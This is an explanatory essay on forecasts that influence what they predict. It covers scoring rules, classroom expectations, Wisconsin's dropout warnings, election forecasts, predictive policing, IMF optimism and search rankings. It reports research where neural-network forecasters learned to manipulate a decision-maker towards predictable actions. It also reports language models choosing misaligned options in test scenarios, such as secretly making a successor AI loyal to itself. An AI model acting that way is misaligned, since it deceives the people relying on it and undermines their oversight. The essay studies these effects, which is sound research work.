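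The same problem could make a useful rescue look harmful. Suppose sound banks have a 10% chance of failure and weak banks have an 80% chance, which a rescue would reduce to 50%. The regulator's inspectors can tell them apart, and she rescues only the weak ones. An outsider who can't tell them apart will correctly forecast a 50% chance of failure for banks that the regulator rescues and 10% for the rest. If the regulator mistook that difference for the effect of a rescue, she would stop rescuing weak banks, and 80% of them would fail instead of 50%.

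Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem in their main results by assuming that no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. They also admit that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

### Lying about the action nobody takes

Even if both assumptions hold, the forecaster may have a reason to lie. People see only what follows from the action they choose, so they can't score the forecasts for the other actions.

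Hudson describes an intensive care unit where a certain type of patient has a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. The hospital asks a forecaster to predict mortality under each and chooses the care with the lower prediction. If she is honest, patients get extra care, and her expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If she says that 95% would die with extra care, the hospital gives ordinary care and 90% die, as she forecast. Her expected error falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and her false forecast about extra care is never tested because no patients receive it.

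In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied a single forecaster advising a decision-maker who always takes the action that looks best. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that the decision-maker always chooses the best action. Such rules are attractive because the designer doesn't have to specify how good or bad each outcome would be.

Boeken and colleagues show that without limits on how people respond to forecasts, even the forecast for the action they do take may be dishonest. Suppose a crisis never happens under a safe policy but has a 50% chance of happening under a risky one. An official will adopt the safe policy only if the forecaster says it carries exactly a 10% chance of a crisis. Otherwise he will adopt the risky one. An honest forecaster would say 0% for the safe policy, so the official would choose the risky one and her expected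 squared error would be 0.25. If she says 10%, he chooses the safe policy and her error is only 0.01. Nobody behaves quite like this official, but the example shows that conditioning on the action doesn't by itself make honesty the forecaster's best strategy.

### Paying for results, or for honesty alone

One remedy is to reward the forecaster for how well the decision turns out. Suppose the hospital pays her 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. An honest pair of forecasts earns her 0.8 on average, while a pair that leads to ordinary care earns her 0.1, so she no longer gains by keeping patients from extra care.

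This payment alone doesn't encourage exact forecasts. If she said that 40% would die with extra care, the hospital would still give it and she would still earn 0.8. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy, small enough that it can never outweigh the difference between a good decision and a bad one. If the bonus is 0.5 × (1 − squared error), she expects 0.8 + 0.42 = 1.22 if she forecasts honestly, but only 0.1 + 0.455 = 0.555 if she lies to make the hospital choose ordinary care.

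But the hospital is now paying the forecaster to influence its decision in a direction the hospital has chosen. That is sensible when everybody agrees on what a good outcome is, as they do about patients' survival. For many other decisions, the designer would have to assign a number to every outcome that matters.

Another remedy keeps the reward tied to accuracy but removes the advantage of predictable outcomes. Boeken and colleagues propose leaving out q(1 − q), the part of the expected squared error that steering can reduce, and scoring only (p − q)², the gap between the forecast and the probability it produces. Nobody can observe q directly, but if n similar cases follow the same forecast and a fraction f of them end in the event, the formula

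(f − p)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1)

gives the right gap on average. The subtraction corrects for chance variation, so a single estimate can be negative.

This reverses the analyst's incentive in the bank example. Her honest forecast of 50% has a gap of zero, while a forecast of 100%, one of her two best under the Brier score, has a gap of 0.04. She therefore gains nothing by making failures more predictable.

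The method needs at least two similar cases for each forecast it scores, so it doesn't work for a single election. It also can't check forecasts for actions that nobody takes. In the intensive care unit, a forecaster who lied about extra care would get the same perfect score as an honest one, so she would no longer have a reason to lie, but she would have no reason to tell the truth either.

### Choosing at random

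A decision-maker can give the forecaster that reason by sometimes taking an action that looks worse. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) studied this for markets in which experts improve one another's forecasts. Suppose a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market currently gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third.

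If she says so, the company chooses wind. She earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the wind forecast and nobody will see how solar would have done. If she also says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she believes is the worse option, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues prove that a market can reliably reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The company also has to divide each expert's score by the probability of the action it took. If it chooses wind 90% of the time and solar 10%, it multiplies scores for solar by ten. Each forecast then counts as much, on average, as if the company had tried both actions. The expert expects to gain 2/9 by correcting the solar forecast, however likely the company is to choose solar, and to lose 0.32 by lying about wind.

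They compare the company to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If students know that some questions are more likely to be marked, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and making the less likely ones count for more when they are.

This method randomises the action, unlike the tests that hide some forecasts at random. It also helps with the problem of weak banks, because a bank that the regulator rescues by lottery is not weaker on average than one she leaves alone. But the method can do severe harm. If the hospital withheld extra care from a random 1% of these patients, about seven more would die for every thousand it treated. A smaller probability does less harm but makes the rare scores larger and more erratic, so the forecaster needs far more data to learn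 from them. Few people would keep a promise to follow the lottery when the action could be catastrophic.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking experts to forecast a proxy for each action's consequences. The decision-maker can observe the proxy whichever action they take, so they can score every forecast and still choose the action that looks best. Presumably the method is only as good as the connection between the proxy and the consequences they care about.

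### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's joint scoring rules avoid both the lottery and the need to put a value on every outcome. They require at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's joint score is her score under an ordinary proper rule minus the average of the others' scores, so the joint scores always add up to zero. If the forecasters all make the same forecasts and the hospital switches to a type of care that is easier to predict, their ordinary scores improve by the same amount, so nobody's joint score changes.

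The hospital also needs a rule for disagreements. For each type of care, it uses the most favourable forecast it receives. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, calls this policy optimistic. Suppose both forecasters have told the hospital that 95% of patients would die with extra care. The hospital gives ordinary care, and each forecaster scores zero. But if one of them switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital uses her forecast and gives extra care. Her rival's forecast was 75 percentage points off, so she expects to win by 0.75², or about 0.56. Each forecaster therefore has an incentive to abandon the shared lie.

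The opposite lie, that only 5% would die with ordinary care, fails too. If both forecasters tell it, the hospital gives ordinary care. Either forecaster can then switch to the true figure of 90% without changing the decision, because the hospital still uses the other's 5%. The one who switches wins by 0.85², or about 0.72.

Hudson proves that this works for any number of forecasters above one. The result concerns equilibria, in which no forecaster can improve her expected score by changing only her own forecasts. Everyone forecasting honestly is always an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action he would prefer if he knew the truth, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may still be wrong, but nobody gains from making them wrong, and a large error lets a rival gain by exposing it.

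Another theorem shows that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve such a result. Hudson infers that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident. The method also works for long lists of actions, because the decision-maker can repeatedly split the list in half and ask which half to keep. Choosing among 1,024 possible lunches would take only ten comparisons.

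Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an invented world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision-maker relied on the networks' forecasts, and the training was designed to take into account how the forecasts affected its choice. Under ordinary scoring, the networks became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but their average accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply. They steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and the value of its decisions soon stopped rising. Networks trained under zero-sum scoring became more accurate about all the actions, and the decision-maker's choices kept improving.

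In another test, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision-maker. Zero-sum training between two slightly different forecasts from the same network removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training that ignored the forecasts' influence.

These results are encouraging, but the theory assumes that all the forecasters have the same information. Suppose one of them knows that 80% of patients survive with treatment X and 60% with treatment Y, while her rival believes the figures are 40% and 10%. If she is honest, the hospital chooses X, and she expects to win by (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16. If she says that only 50% survive with X, the hospital chooses Y, and she expects to win by (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25. She therefore has an incentive to steer the hospital towards the treatment her rival forecasts least accurately, even though it saves fewer patients.

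Hudson considers this assumption less worrying when both forecasts come from the same AI model, and leaves relaxing it to future research. Two companies' models, or two human experts, would often know different things. The method is promising, but nobody has yet shown that it works with real data.

### What readers still do

These designs are a good answer to the second premise of the four-premise argument. Rewarding accuracy needn't reward influence if the forecaster is rewarded only for hidden answers, for the gap between forecast and probability, or for beating an equally informed rival. But the designs change only what the forecaster is rewarded for, so a model might still exploit its influence without ever having been rewarded for it, as it might after training on a fixed archive.

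The first premise largely holds, since all the designs except sealing produce forecasts for people to use. An honest forecast about extra care changes which patients live, which is why the hospital asked for it. When people read a counterfactual oracle's answer, the bank's chance of failure rises from 30% to 38%, even though the oracle has no incentive to affect it.

Sometimes a forecaster can't choose a neutral forecast. If depositors respond according to R(p) = 3p² − 2p³, forecasts of 0% and 100% both have a gap of zero, so scoring the gap gives the analyst no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank. A counterfactual forecast would determine which figure she publishes, but publishing it would still change the bank's chance of failure. If that chance were 10% without any forecast, publishing the figure would lower it to about 3%, and if it were 60%, publishing would raise it to about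 65%.

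## Measured effects of predictions on people and machines

The bank's response to forecasts is invented, and the strength of that response helps determine whether the analyst gains by exaggerating. Under the first premise of the four-premise argument, a forecast that people use becomes one of the causes of what it forecasts, but its influence could be too small to notice. Researchers have measured the influence of predictions in schools, elections, national economies and language models, with estimates ranging from almost nothing to more than 70 percentage points.

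### What teachers expect of their pupils

In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published the best-known experiment on self-fulfilling predictions. They gave the children at an American elementary school a disguised IQ test and told the teachers which pupils would probably spurt ahead that year. *20 psychological principles for teachers #11 Expectations* explains that they had picked these pupils, about 20% of the school, at random. Any later difference between the two groups therefore had to come from the predictions' influence or from chance. When Rosenthal and Jacobson tested the children again, the named pupils had gained about 12 IQ points and the others about 8. The four-point difference is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation on a typical IQ test.

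Critics soon disputed the measurements. Simply Psychology's *Pygmalion Effect* reports that Robert Thorndike found the children's starting scores implausible, and that a 1971 reanalysis traced the result to a few extreme scores in one or two grades. Rosenthal repeated the experiment at another school and found no effect, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021). Nearly 20 years after the original study, Wineburg (1987) still considered the evidence inconclusive on whether expectations change IQ.

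The evidence that expectations affect schoolwork is better. In *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur in classrooms but are typically small. Slightly more than a third of the attempts to replicate the original experiment produced a statistically significant effect. If there were no effect, only about one attempt in 40 should produce a significant result in the predicted direction. A third is about what a real but small effect would produce if many studies were too small to detect it. Unpublished failures could make the true share lower.

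Outside experiments, a teacher forms her expectations from pupils' past marks, homework and behaviour, so they can be correct without influencing anyone. To separate accuracy from influence, researchers compare pupils who started the year at the same level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pupils a teacher expects to do well finish the year 20 points ahead of the rest but started it 17 points ahead. Her expectations can then explain at most about three of the 20 points. Even those three may reflect something she noticed that wasn't in the records, such as a pupil's growing interest in the subject.

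Lee Jussim's chapter *Teacher Expectations* concludes from many studies of this kind that expectations predict achievement mainly because they are accurate, and calls the effects of expectations "weak, fragile, and fleeting". Jussim and Harber found that these effects don't build up much from one teacher to the next, and may be more likely to fade. This makes it less likely that earlier teachers' expectations created much of the 17-point lead.

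They also thought that powerful effects might occur among pupils from stigmatised groups, so the effect on some children could be larger than the small average. Education Next's *The Power of Teacher Expectations* describes how this could happen. If a teacher expects little of certain pupils, she may give her time to others, and the pupils she overlooks may come to share her view of them. Both mechanisms are plausible, but they aren't evidence that the average effect is large.

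In a 1984 analysis of 18 experiments, Stephen Raudenbush found that predictions were more likely to sway teachers who heard them before getting to know the pupils. A teacher who has taught a child for some months has her own evidence and presumably trusts it more than a researcher's list.

### A dropout warning in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that estimated how likely each middle-school pupil was to finish high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, family income and school size, to label the pupil's risk of not graduating as low, moderate or high. School counsellors used the labels to decide whom to help first. The department wanted its warnings to turn out wrong, since help for high-risk pupils should make them more likely to graduate.

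*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 pupils who received a score in eighth grade for their predicted chance of graduating. Nearly 97% of pupils rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those rated moderate-risk and just under 70% of those rated high-risk. The system ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80, but its probabilities were much too pessimistic. White pupils with a score of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. Pupils who were not white graduated at that rate when their score was about 60%, so a school that worked up from the lowest scores would reach them later than white pupils with the same real risk.

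This pessimism may reflect schools rescuing pupils who would otherwise have dropped out. Perdomo and colleagues tested this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just either side of a cut-off. For most pupils, the high-risk label applied if the score was below about 75.5%, so pupils who scored 75% and 76% were nearly identical, but only the first group received the label. Among 1,888 pupils within one point of the cut-off, the label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Moving from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

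A gain of 4.8 points would be worth having, because it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or a slight harm, and even the top of the interval is far too small to explain why pupils with a score of 35% graduated 80% of the time.

The estimate also helps to show whether the system was accurate because it identified pupils who were already at risk or because its labels changed their outcomes. The graduation rate of high-risk pupils was about 27 percentage points lower than that of low-risk pupils. If the label reduced graduation by two points, the worst case in the interval, it would explain only two of those 27. If it helped pupils, the gap would have been wider without it. So almost all of the system's ability to rank pupils seems to have come from identifying existing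 risk. The main weakness of this argument is that the estimate applies to pupils near the cut-off, and those with much lower scores may have responded differently.

One possible reason accurate warnings achieved so little is that schools didn't know what to do with them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no set response to a high-risk score and kept no systematic record of what they did. Another is that the causes of dropping out were largely outside a counsellor's control. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and Perdomo and colleagues found that information about schools and districts alone would have identified pupils to help about as well as the individual scores did.

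Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere also found modest effects. In one, researchers assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools, with roughly 38,000 pupils in total, to use an early warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year, slightly fewer pupils in those schools were chronically absent, but the system did not affect suspensions or the share of pupils with low average grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that such systems can also reduce course failures. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether the systems increase graduation rates.

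A risk label could also discourage pupils. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes former pupils who thought the algorithm singled out students of colour and denied them a chance. If tutoring helps some pupils by eight points and the label harms others by about as much, the average effect would be close to zero even though the forecast affected many pupils. Perdomo and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they analysed groups such as non-white pupils separately, but gains and losses could still cancel out within each group.

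### Election forecasts and turnout

Most voters can decide to stay at home more easily than a pupil can decide to graduate. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes studied forecasts that give a candidate's probability of winning instead of the expected share of the vote. A small lead in votes can mean a large probability of winning. In their survey of 4,151 Americans, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote had an 87% chance of victory. People who saw the 55% figure expected her to get 56.5% of the vote, on average. People who saw only the 87% figure expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide.

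To test whether this affects turnout, they had 1,171 people play a voting game. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams at random. Voting cost $1 and improved the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a forecast that supposedly came from a poll of the players but was in fact random. A forecast 20 points away from even odds reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away reduced it by 6.9 points. Changing the expected vote share had no detectable effect.

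The game isolates the effect of the forecast well, but it leaves out most of what gets people to the polls, such as a sense of duty, family habits and campaign workers at the door. Its players were volunteers from an online panel, voting for a team they had just joined.

Lower turnout needn't change who wins. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that players on the leading and trailing teams responded differently. Suppose candidate A has 1,000 supporters, candidate B has 980, and 60% of each group would normally vote, so A would win 600 to 588. If a forecast of an easy win for A cuts turnout by 3.4 points on both sides, she still wins, by 566 to about 555. But the forecast would make itself wrong if only A's supporters read it, because she would then lose by 566 to 588.

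Westwood and colleagues suspect that roughly this happened in the 2016 American presidential election. The websites that published such forecasts had mostly left-leaning audiences, and the forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning. She lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. The effect in the game was large enough to matter at those margins, but nobody knows how many of her supporters stayed home because of a forecast. Survey respondents who expected one candidate to win easily were about 2.5% less likely to vote, but that may only be because people who care less about politics pay less attention to how close a race is.

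Field experiments on perceived closeness and turnout have had mixed results. In one cited by Westwood and colleagues, people who heard by telephone that a race was close were more likely to vote, but postcards with the same message had no effect, perhaps because people didn't read them. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues avoided that problem in *One in a Million* (2017) by asking voters in the 2010 elections for state governors how close they thought the race was, before and after showing them a poll. The polls changed their beliefs but not whether they voted. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that the effect in the game carries over to real elections.

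The largest effect comes from France. Some overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had revealed the likely winner, until a reform moved their voting earlier. Rebecca Morton and colleagues (2015) compared elections before and after the change. Knowing the exit polls reduced turnout by about 12 percentage points, according to Westwood and colleagues. Morton's study also found that people who did vote were more likely to choose the expected winner, which is called a bandwagon effect. An exit poll is far more conclusive than a forecast made weeks ahead, so 12 points is probably close to an upper limit for ordinary forecasts. The two effects can offset each other if the leading candidate gains votes from the bandwagon but loses complacent supporters who stay home.

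Forecasts may move markets more easily than voters. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial results and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Their price on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%, and the yield on American government bonds briefly rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. The forecast may not have caused these moves, because traders were watching the same partial results and could have misread them on their own. Most people had already voted, so the forecast had little chance of affecting the election.

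### Patrols that produce their own data

Police forecasts can influence the figures used to judge them, even if nobody outside the department reads the forecasts. Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018) modeled this mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They did not measure what happened in a city, but their model shows how far the loop in King and Mertens's story of the police captains could go.

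In a simple model of predictive policing, an urn starts with one red ball for neighbourhood A and one blue ball for neighbourhood B. Each day the police department draws a ball, sends a patrol to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officers discover a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The mix of colours represents the forecast, and the discovered crimes represent the new data.

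Even if the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols depends on early luck. A few early discoveries of crime in one neighbourhood bring more patrols there, which discover more crime. The share of patrols that go to A is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0% to 100%.

If the rates differ, almost all patrols eventually go to the neighbourhood with more crime. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 20% of days in A and 10% of days in B, so that two thirds of the crime is in A. On average, the number of blue balls (for B) grows like the square root of the number of red balls (for A). When there are about 100 red balls, there are about 10 blue ones, and A gets 91% of the patrols. This happens much more slowly when the rates are close. At 11% and 10%, the urn would need about 100 billion red balls to reach the same 10-to-1 ratio, so in practice early luck would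 matter far more than the difference in crime.

Ensign and colleagues suggest giving a discovered crime less weight the more often patrols visit the place where it was found. The forecast then settles at the true share, two thirds in the example. This weighting follows the same idea as multiplying an expert's score when the company takes an unlikely action. Ensign and colleagues also found that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but don't remove it.

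In this model the forecast changes how much crime the police discover, not how much occurs. Fybish and Susnjak similarly distinguish feedback loops that change outcomes from those that change which cases enter the data. For example, a bank that refuses risky applicants never learns whether they would have repaid. Loops of the second kind may be more common, because a police department or a bank can produce them without anyone else reacting to its forecasts.

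### Growth forecasts that work against themselves

In *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, Paul Beaudry and Tim Willems (2022) found that overly optimistic growth forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) led to weaker growth over the medium term, even though optimism might be expected to encourage investment and so make the forecasts come true. The IMF lends to governments and advises them on policy.

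Countries with over-optimistic forecasts may differ from others in many ways, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Beaudry and Willems instead used changes of IMF mission chief, the economist who leads the IMF's work on a country. Chiefs move from one country to another, and some are habitually more optimistic than others. When an optimist replaces a pessimist, the forecast tends to rise for reasons that have little to do with the country's economy, which makes the change somewhat like a random one.

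Countries that had received overly optimistic forecasts were later more likely to suffer recessions, budget problems and trouble paying for imports and foreign debts. Borrowing seems to explain this. A government that expects 4% growth can justify more debt than one that expects 2%, and so can companies and households. When the growth doesn't arrive, they all have to cut back at the same time, and growth falls further.

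The method can't easily separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of advice, because a chief who is optimistic about growth may also give more relaxed advice about spending. If the forecast itself is responsible, however, it causes part of its own error. A forecast of 4% for an economy that would have grown by 3% is initially one point too high, but if the extra debt lowers growth to 2%, the error becomes two points. The forecaster's accuracy record would then understate how well she had judged the economy.

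### What language models read about AI

Language models learn from a great deal of writing about how AI systems might deceive or disobey their developers. In 2025 the AI researcher Alex Turner suggested that this could create "self-fulfilling misalignment" (misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended). Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models from scratch on different mixtures of text.

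The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard training data was ordinary web text, followed by higher-quality material in a final stage. For one model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI from this data. For others, they added invented articles, stories and research papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly. These additions made up about 1% of the text.

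They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, so these test whether the effect spreads to new situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column shows the models after further training as assistants, when the researchers also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

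| Training text | Questions with matching documents | New questions | Matching questions, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mixture | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AIs added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AIs added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

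The two models with documents added throughout are a good test of influence because they differ mainly in what those documents predicted. Changing the prediction from bad to good behaviour reduced misaligned choices from 51% to 9%. Adding the documents only at the end produced a larger difference, 73 points, with less than a tenth as many tokens. Expressed like the bank's response, the 73-point difference is about 0.7 points for each point of forecast, since the predictions went from AIs that always choose badly to AIs that always choose well.

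The evidence that gloomy writing about AI makes models worse is less consistent. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% doesn't show that the model learned to prefer misaligned options, and there was no rise on the new questions. After assistant training, that model made fewer misaligned choices than the standard one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. But the model trained on the same kind of documents at the end of its training still made more misaligned choices than the standard one, at 43% compared with 34%. So the direction of the effect depended on when the documents appeared in training and what training followed.

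There are other reasons for caution. The researchers trained each version only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between identical runs. The models only answered multiple-choice questions and didn't act on anything. Stories about kindly AIs in ordinary settings, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero an AI companion, worked much less well than documents resembling the test. OLMo 2, an ordinary model of similar size without this treatment, made only 8% misaligned choices under the same final instructions, so a developer may be able to get similar results by other means.

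Whether these documents count as predictions is debatable, since they describe what other AIs did. The best argument that they do is based on how a language model works before assistant training. When the researchers tell it that it is an AI and ask what it chooses, it predicts how a text about such an AI would continue. Its answer is both a forecast of what an AI would do and the choice itself. A pupil who hears that she is likely to fail can decide to prove the teacher wrong, but a model at this stage has no separate step in which it could depart from the prediction. This may be why the effect is so much larger than in the classroom.

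### When the influence is large, and which way it runs

These studies measure different things, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a forecast is likely to matter only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and that its effect on a contest depends on which side it reaches. An election forecast that both sides read may lower turnout without changing the winner, whereas one that reaches only the leader's supporters could make her lose.

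The audience must also give the forecast some weight alongside its own evidence. Teachers who already know a child largely ignore a stranger's prediction, but a government without a better estimate may base its budget on the IMF's. A record of accuracy should increase the audience's trust, so forecasters who predict well can gain influence.

Even a trusted forecast changes little if its readers can't do much about the outcome. Wisconsin's counsellors could offer tutoring but couldn't change a pupil's neighbourhood or a struggling school's budget. A police department has almost complete control over where it looks for crime, and so over much of the crime it records. Doctors who withdraw life support after a poor prognosis have even more control over the outcome.

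Whether people's responses to a forecast make it more or less accurate depends mostly on what they want and what the forecast leads them to do. Counsellors want to prevent the outcome, so their response should make the warning less accurate. A patrol records crime where the forecast predicted it, which makes the forecast look more accurate. The effect doesn't always match what people want, though. Governments that borrowed because of optimistic forecasts presumably wanted the growth, but their borrowing helped to prevent it.

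The first premise is therefore true of many forecasts, but it is not very informative until someone measures the response. The size of the response also limits the second premise. When depositors responded only weakly in the bank example, the best dishonest forecast barely improved the analyst's score. A forecaster with so little influence would usually gain more by learning about banks than by trying to influence them.

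## Large forecasters and the claim that prediction is power

A company whose forecasts reach millions of people can influence outcomes more than an analyst whom few depositors follow. Smith's invisible hand worked through many small merchants, but a navigation app that most of a city's drivers use can fill or empty a road by changing one forecast.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure this kind of influence. A firm's performative power is the most it could change people's behaviour, on average, by changing its predictions:

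P = the maximum over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what she would do if the firm switched to another predictor, f. The investigator chooses dist, a measure of how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner apply the idea to traffic forecasts. Suppose an app has 1,000 users who cross a river by bridge or tunnel, and the distance is 1 if a driver changes route and 0 if she doesn't. If the app could make at most 300 drivers change, its power is 0.3. This holds even if 150 drivers switch each way and neither road gets busier, because the measure counts changes in what each person does.

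The difference q₁ − q₀ measures what one forecast did to one outcome. Performative power also covers forecasts that the firm could have made but didn't. An investigator can estimate it without knowing the firm's motives or defining its market. Defining the market is often a major obstacle in competition cases against online platforms. The firm's power is at least as large as the measured effect of any one change.

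A firm's power also limits what it can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model fitted to existing data has an expected error at most 4LP above that of the best model the firm could find by taking its influence into account. Here P is the firm's power, and L is the most the error can change per unit of change in the data. If only yes-or-no outcomes change and the firm uses the Brier score, L is at most 1, so a firm with a power of 0.01 could reduce its expected error by at most 0.04. For powerful firms, this limit is too loose to be useful. The analyst who has been publishing 50% could change the banks' chance of failure by up to 30 points, so her power is 0.3 and the limit is 1.2, but she would gain only 0.05 by steering.

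### Competition and collusion

Suppose two analysts share the influence that one had before, so the bank's chance of failure is 0.2 + 0.3p₁ + 0.3p₂. The lone analyst got her best score by publishing 0% or 100%. But if one of these two publishes 50%, the other also does best by publishing 50%, which is the honest forecast. They can lower their expected errors from 0.25 to 0.20 each by colluding to publish 100%, in which case the bank fails 80% of the time.

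Hardt and colleagues prove something similar for firms that each serve an equal share of the public. As the number of firms grows, their models approach a stable one, which fits the data the firms together produce. If all the firms collude, they regain the power of a monopoly and can choose the model with the lowest error after accounting for its influence on the data.

Competition reduces the incentive to steer the outcome, but forecasts still influence it. With two honest analysts, the bank fails 50% of the time, compared with 20% if neither publishes.

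Hardt and colleagues also study people who change their behaviour to get a favourable decision. If a loan is worth $500 to an applicant and her best alternative is worth $300, she will spend up to $200 on meeting the lender's requirements. A lender without competitors has the most power if it can set different requirements for each applicant. But if two lenders offer the same loan and applicants always choose the better deal, competition pushes the requirements down to the lowest level at which the lenders don't lose money. Each lender's performative power then falls to zero. Real customers are slower to switch, so lenders probably keep some power.

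### An experiment on search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the European Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The case depended partly on how far a search engine can redirect people by rearranging its results. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this effect without Google's help. A ranking reflects a prediction about which results people will find useful, though it isn't quite a forecast.

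The researchers recruited 85 people to install a browser extension called Powermeter. Whenever a participant searched on Google, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. It made the change in about 40 milliseconds, before the page became visible. Participants who repeated a search saw the same arrangement. The extension recorded which position people clicked, but not what they searched for.

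Over five months, the researchers collected 56,971 clicks and kept 45,625 for analysis. The top result on Google normally received 43% of clicks. When it swapped places with the second result, its share fell to 24%, a loss of 44% of its clicks. When it swapped with the third, its share fell by 27 percentage points. On searches that normally showed a shopping box, which made up only 3.2% of the data, the top result lost 66% of its clicks if it moved down one place and the page also had distracting advertisements and boxes.

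The first result got the most clicks on average in every arrangement, so a company that checked its ranking against clicks could find support for several different rankings. But Google's ranking wasn't arbitrary, because its usual top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension put them there. As with the lender's hidden flags, random variation showed both that the ranking influenced what people clicked and that it had some success in predicting it.

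These are large effects, although the researchers approached the participants personally rather than sampling users at random. The European Commission had found an effect of similar size in Britain for a drop of two places. The Bing results are much less certain because they come from only about 600 searches. These results also don't show that a forecast could change more important decisions this easily. People lose almost nothing by clicking on one link instead of another, but most would need more persuading to move their savings.

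A search engine's power over a website also depends on where the site's visitors come from. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those visitors arrive when the site is among the top two results. If rearranging the results diverts about 53% of that 70%, Google can redirect about 30% of the site's visitors (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

### Many people, one model

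People who consult an AI model may not think of themselves as an audience, since each asks her own question in private. In *Performative Power in Science*, the philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen distinguishes a prediction from the many copies through which people encounter it. The prediction's power comes from all the copies together and depends on how many people the prediction reaches, whether they accept it, and whether it is relevant to what they do. If a million depositors separately ask one model whether their bank is safe and all get the same answer, the effect could be like that of a newspaper headline. But unlike newspaper readers, the depositors can't easily find out that everyone else got the same answer.

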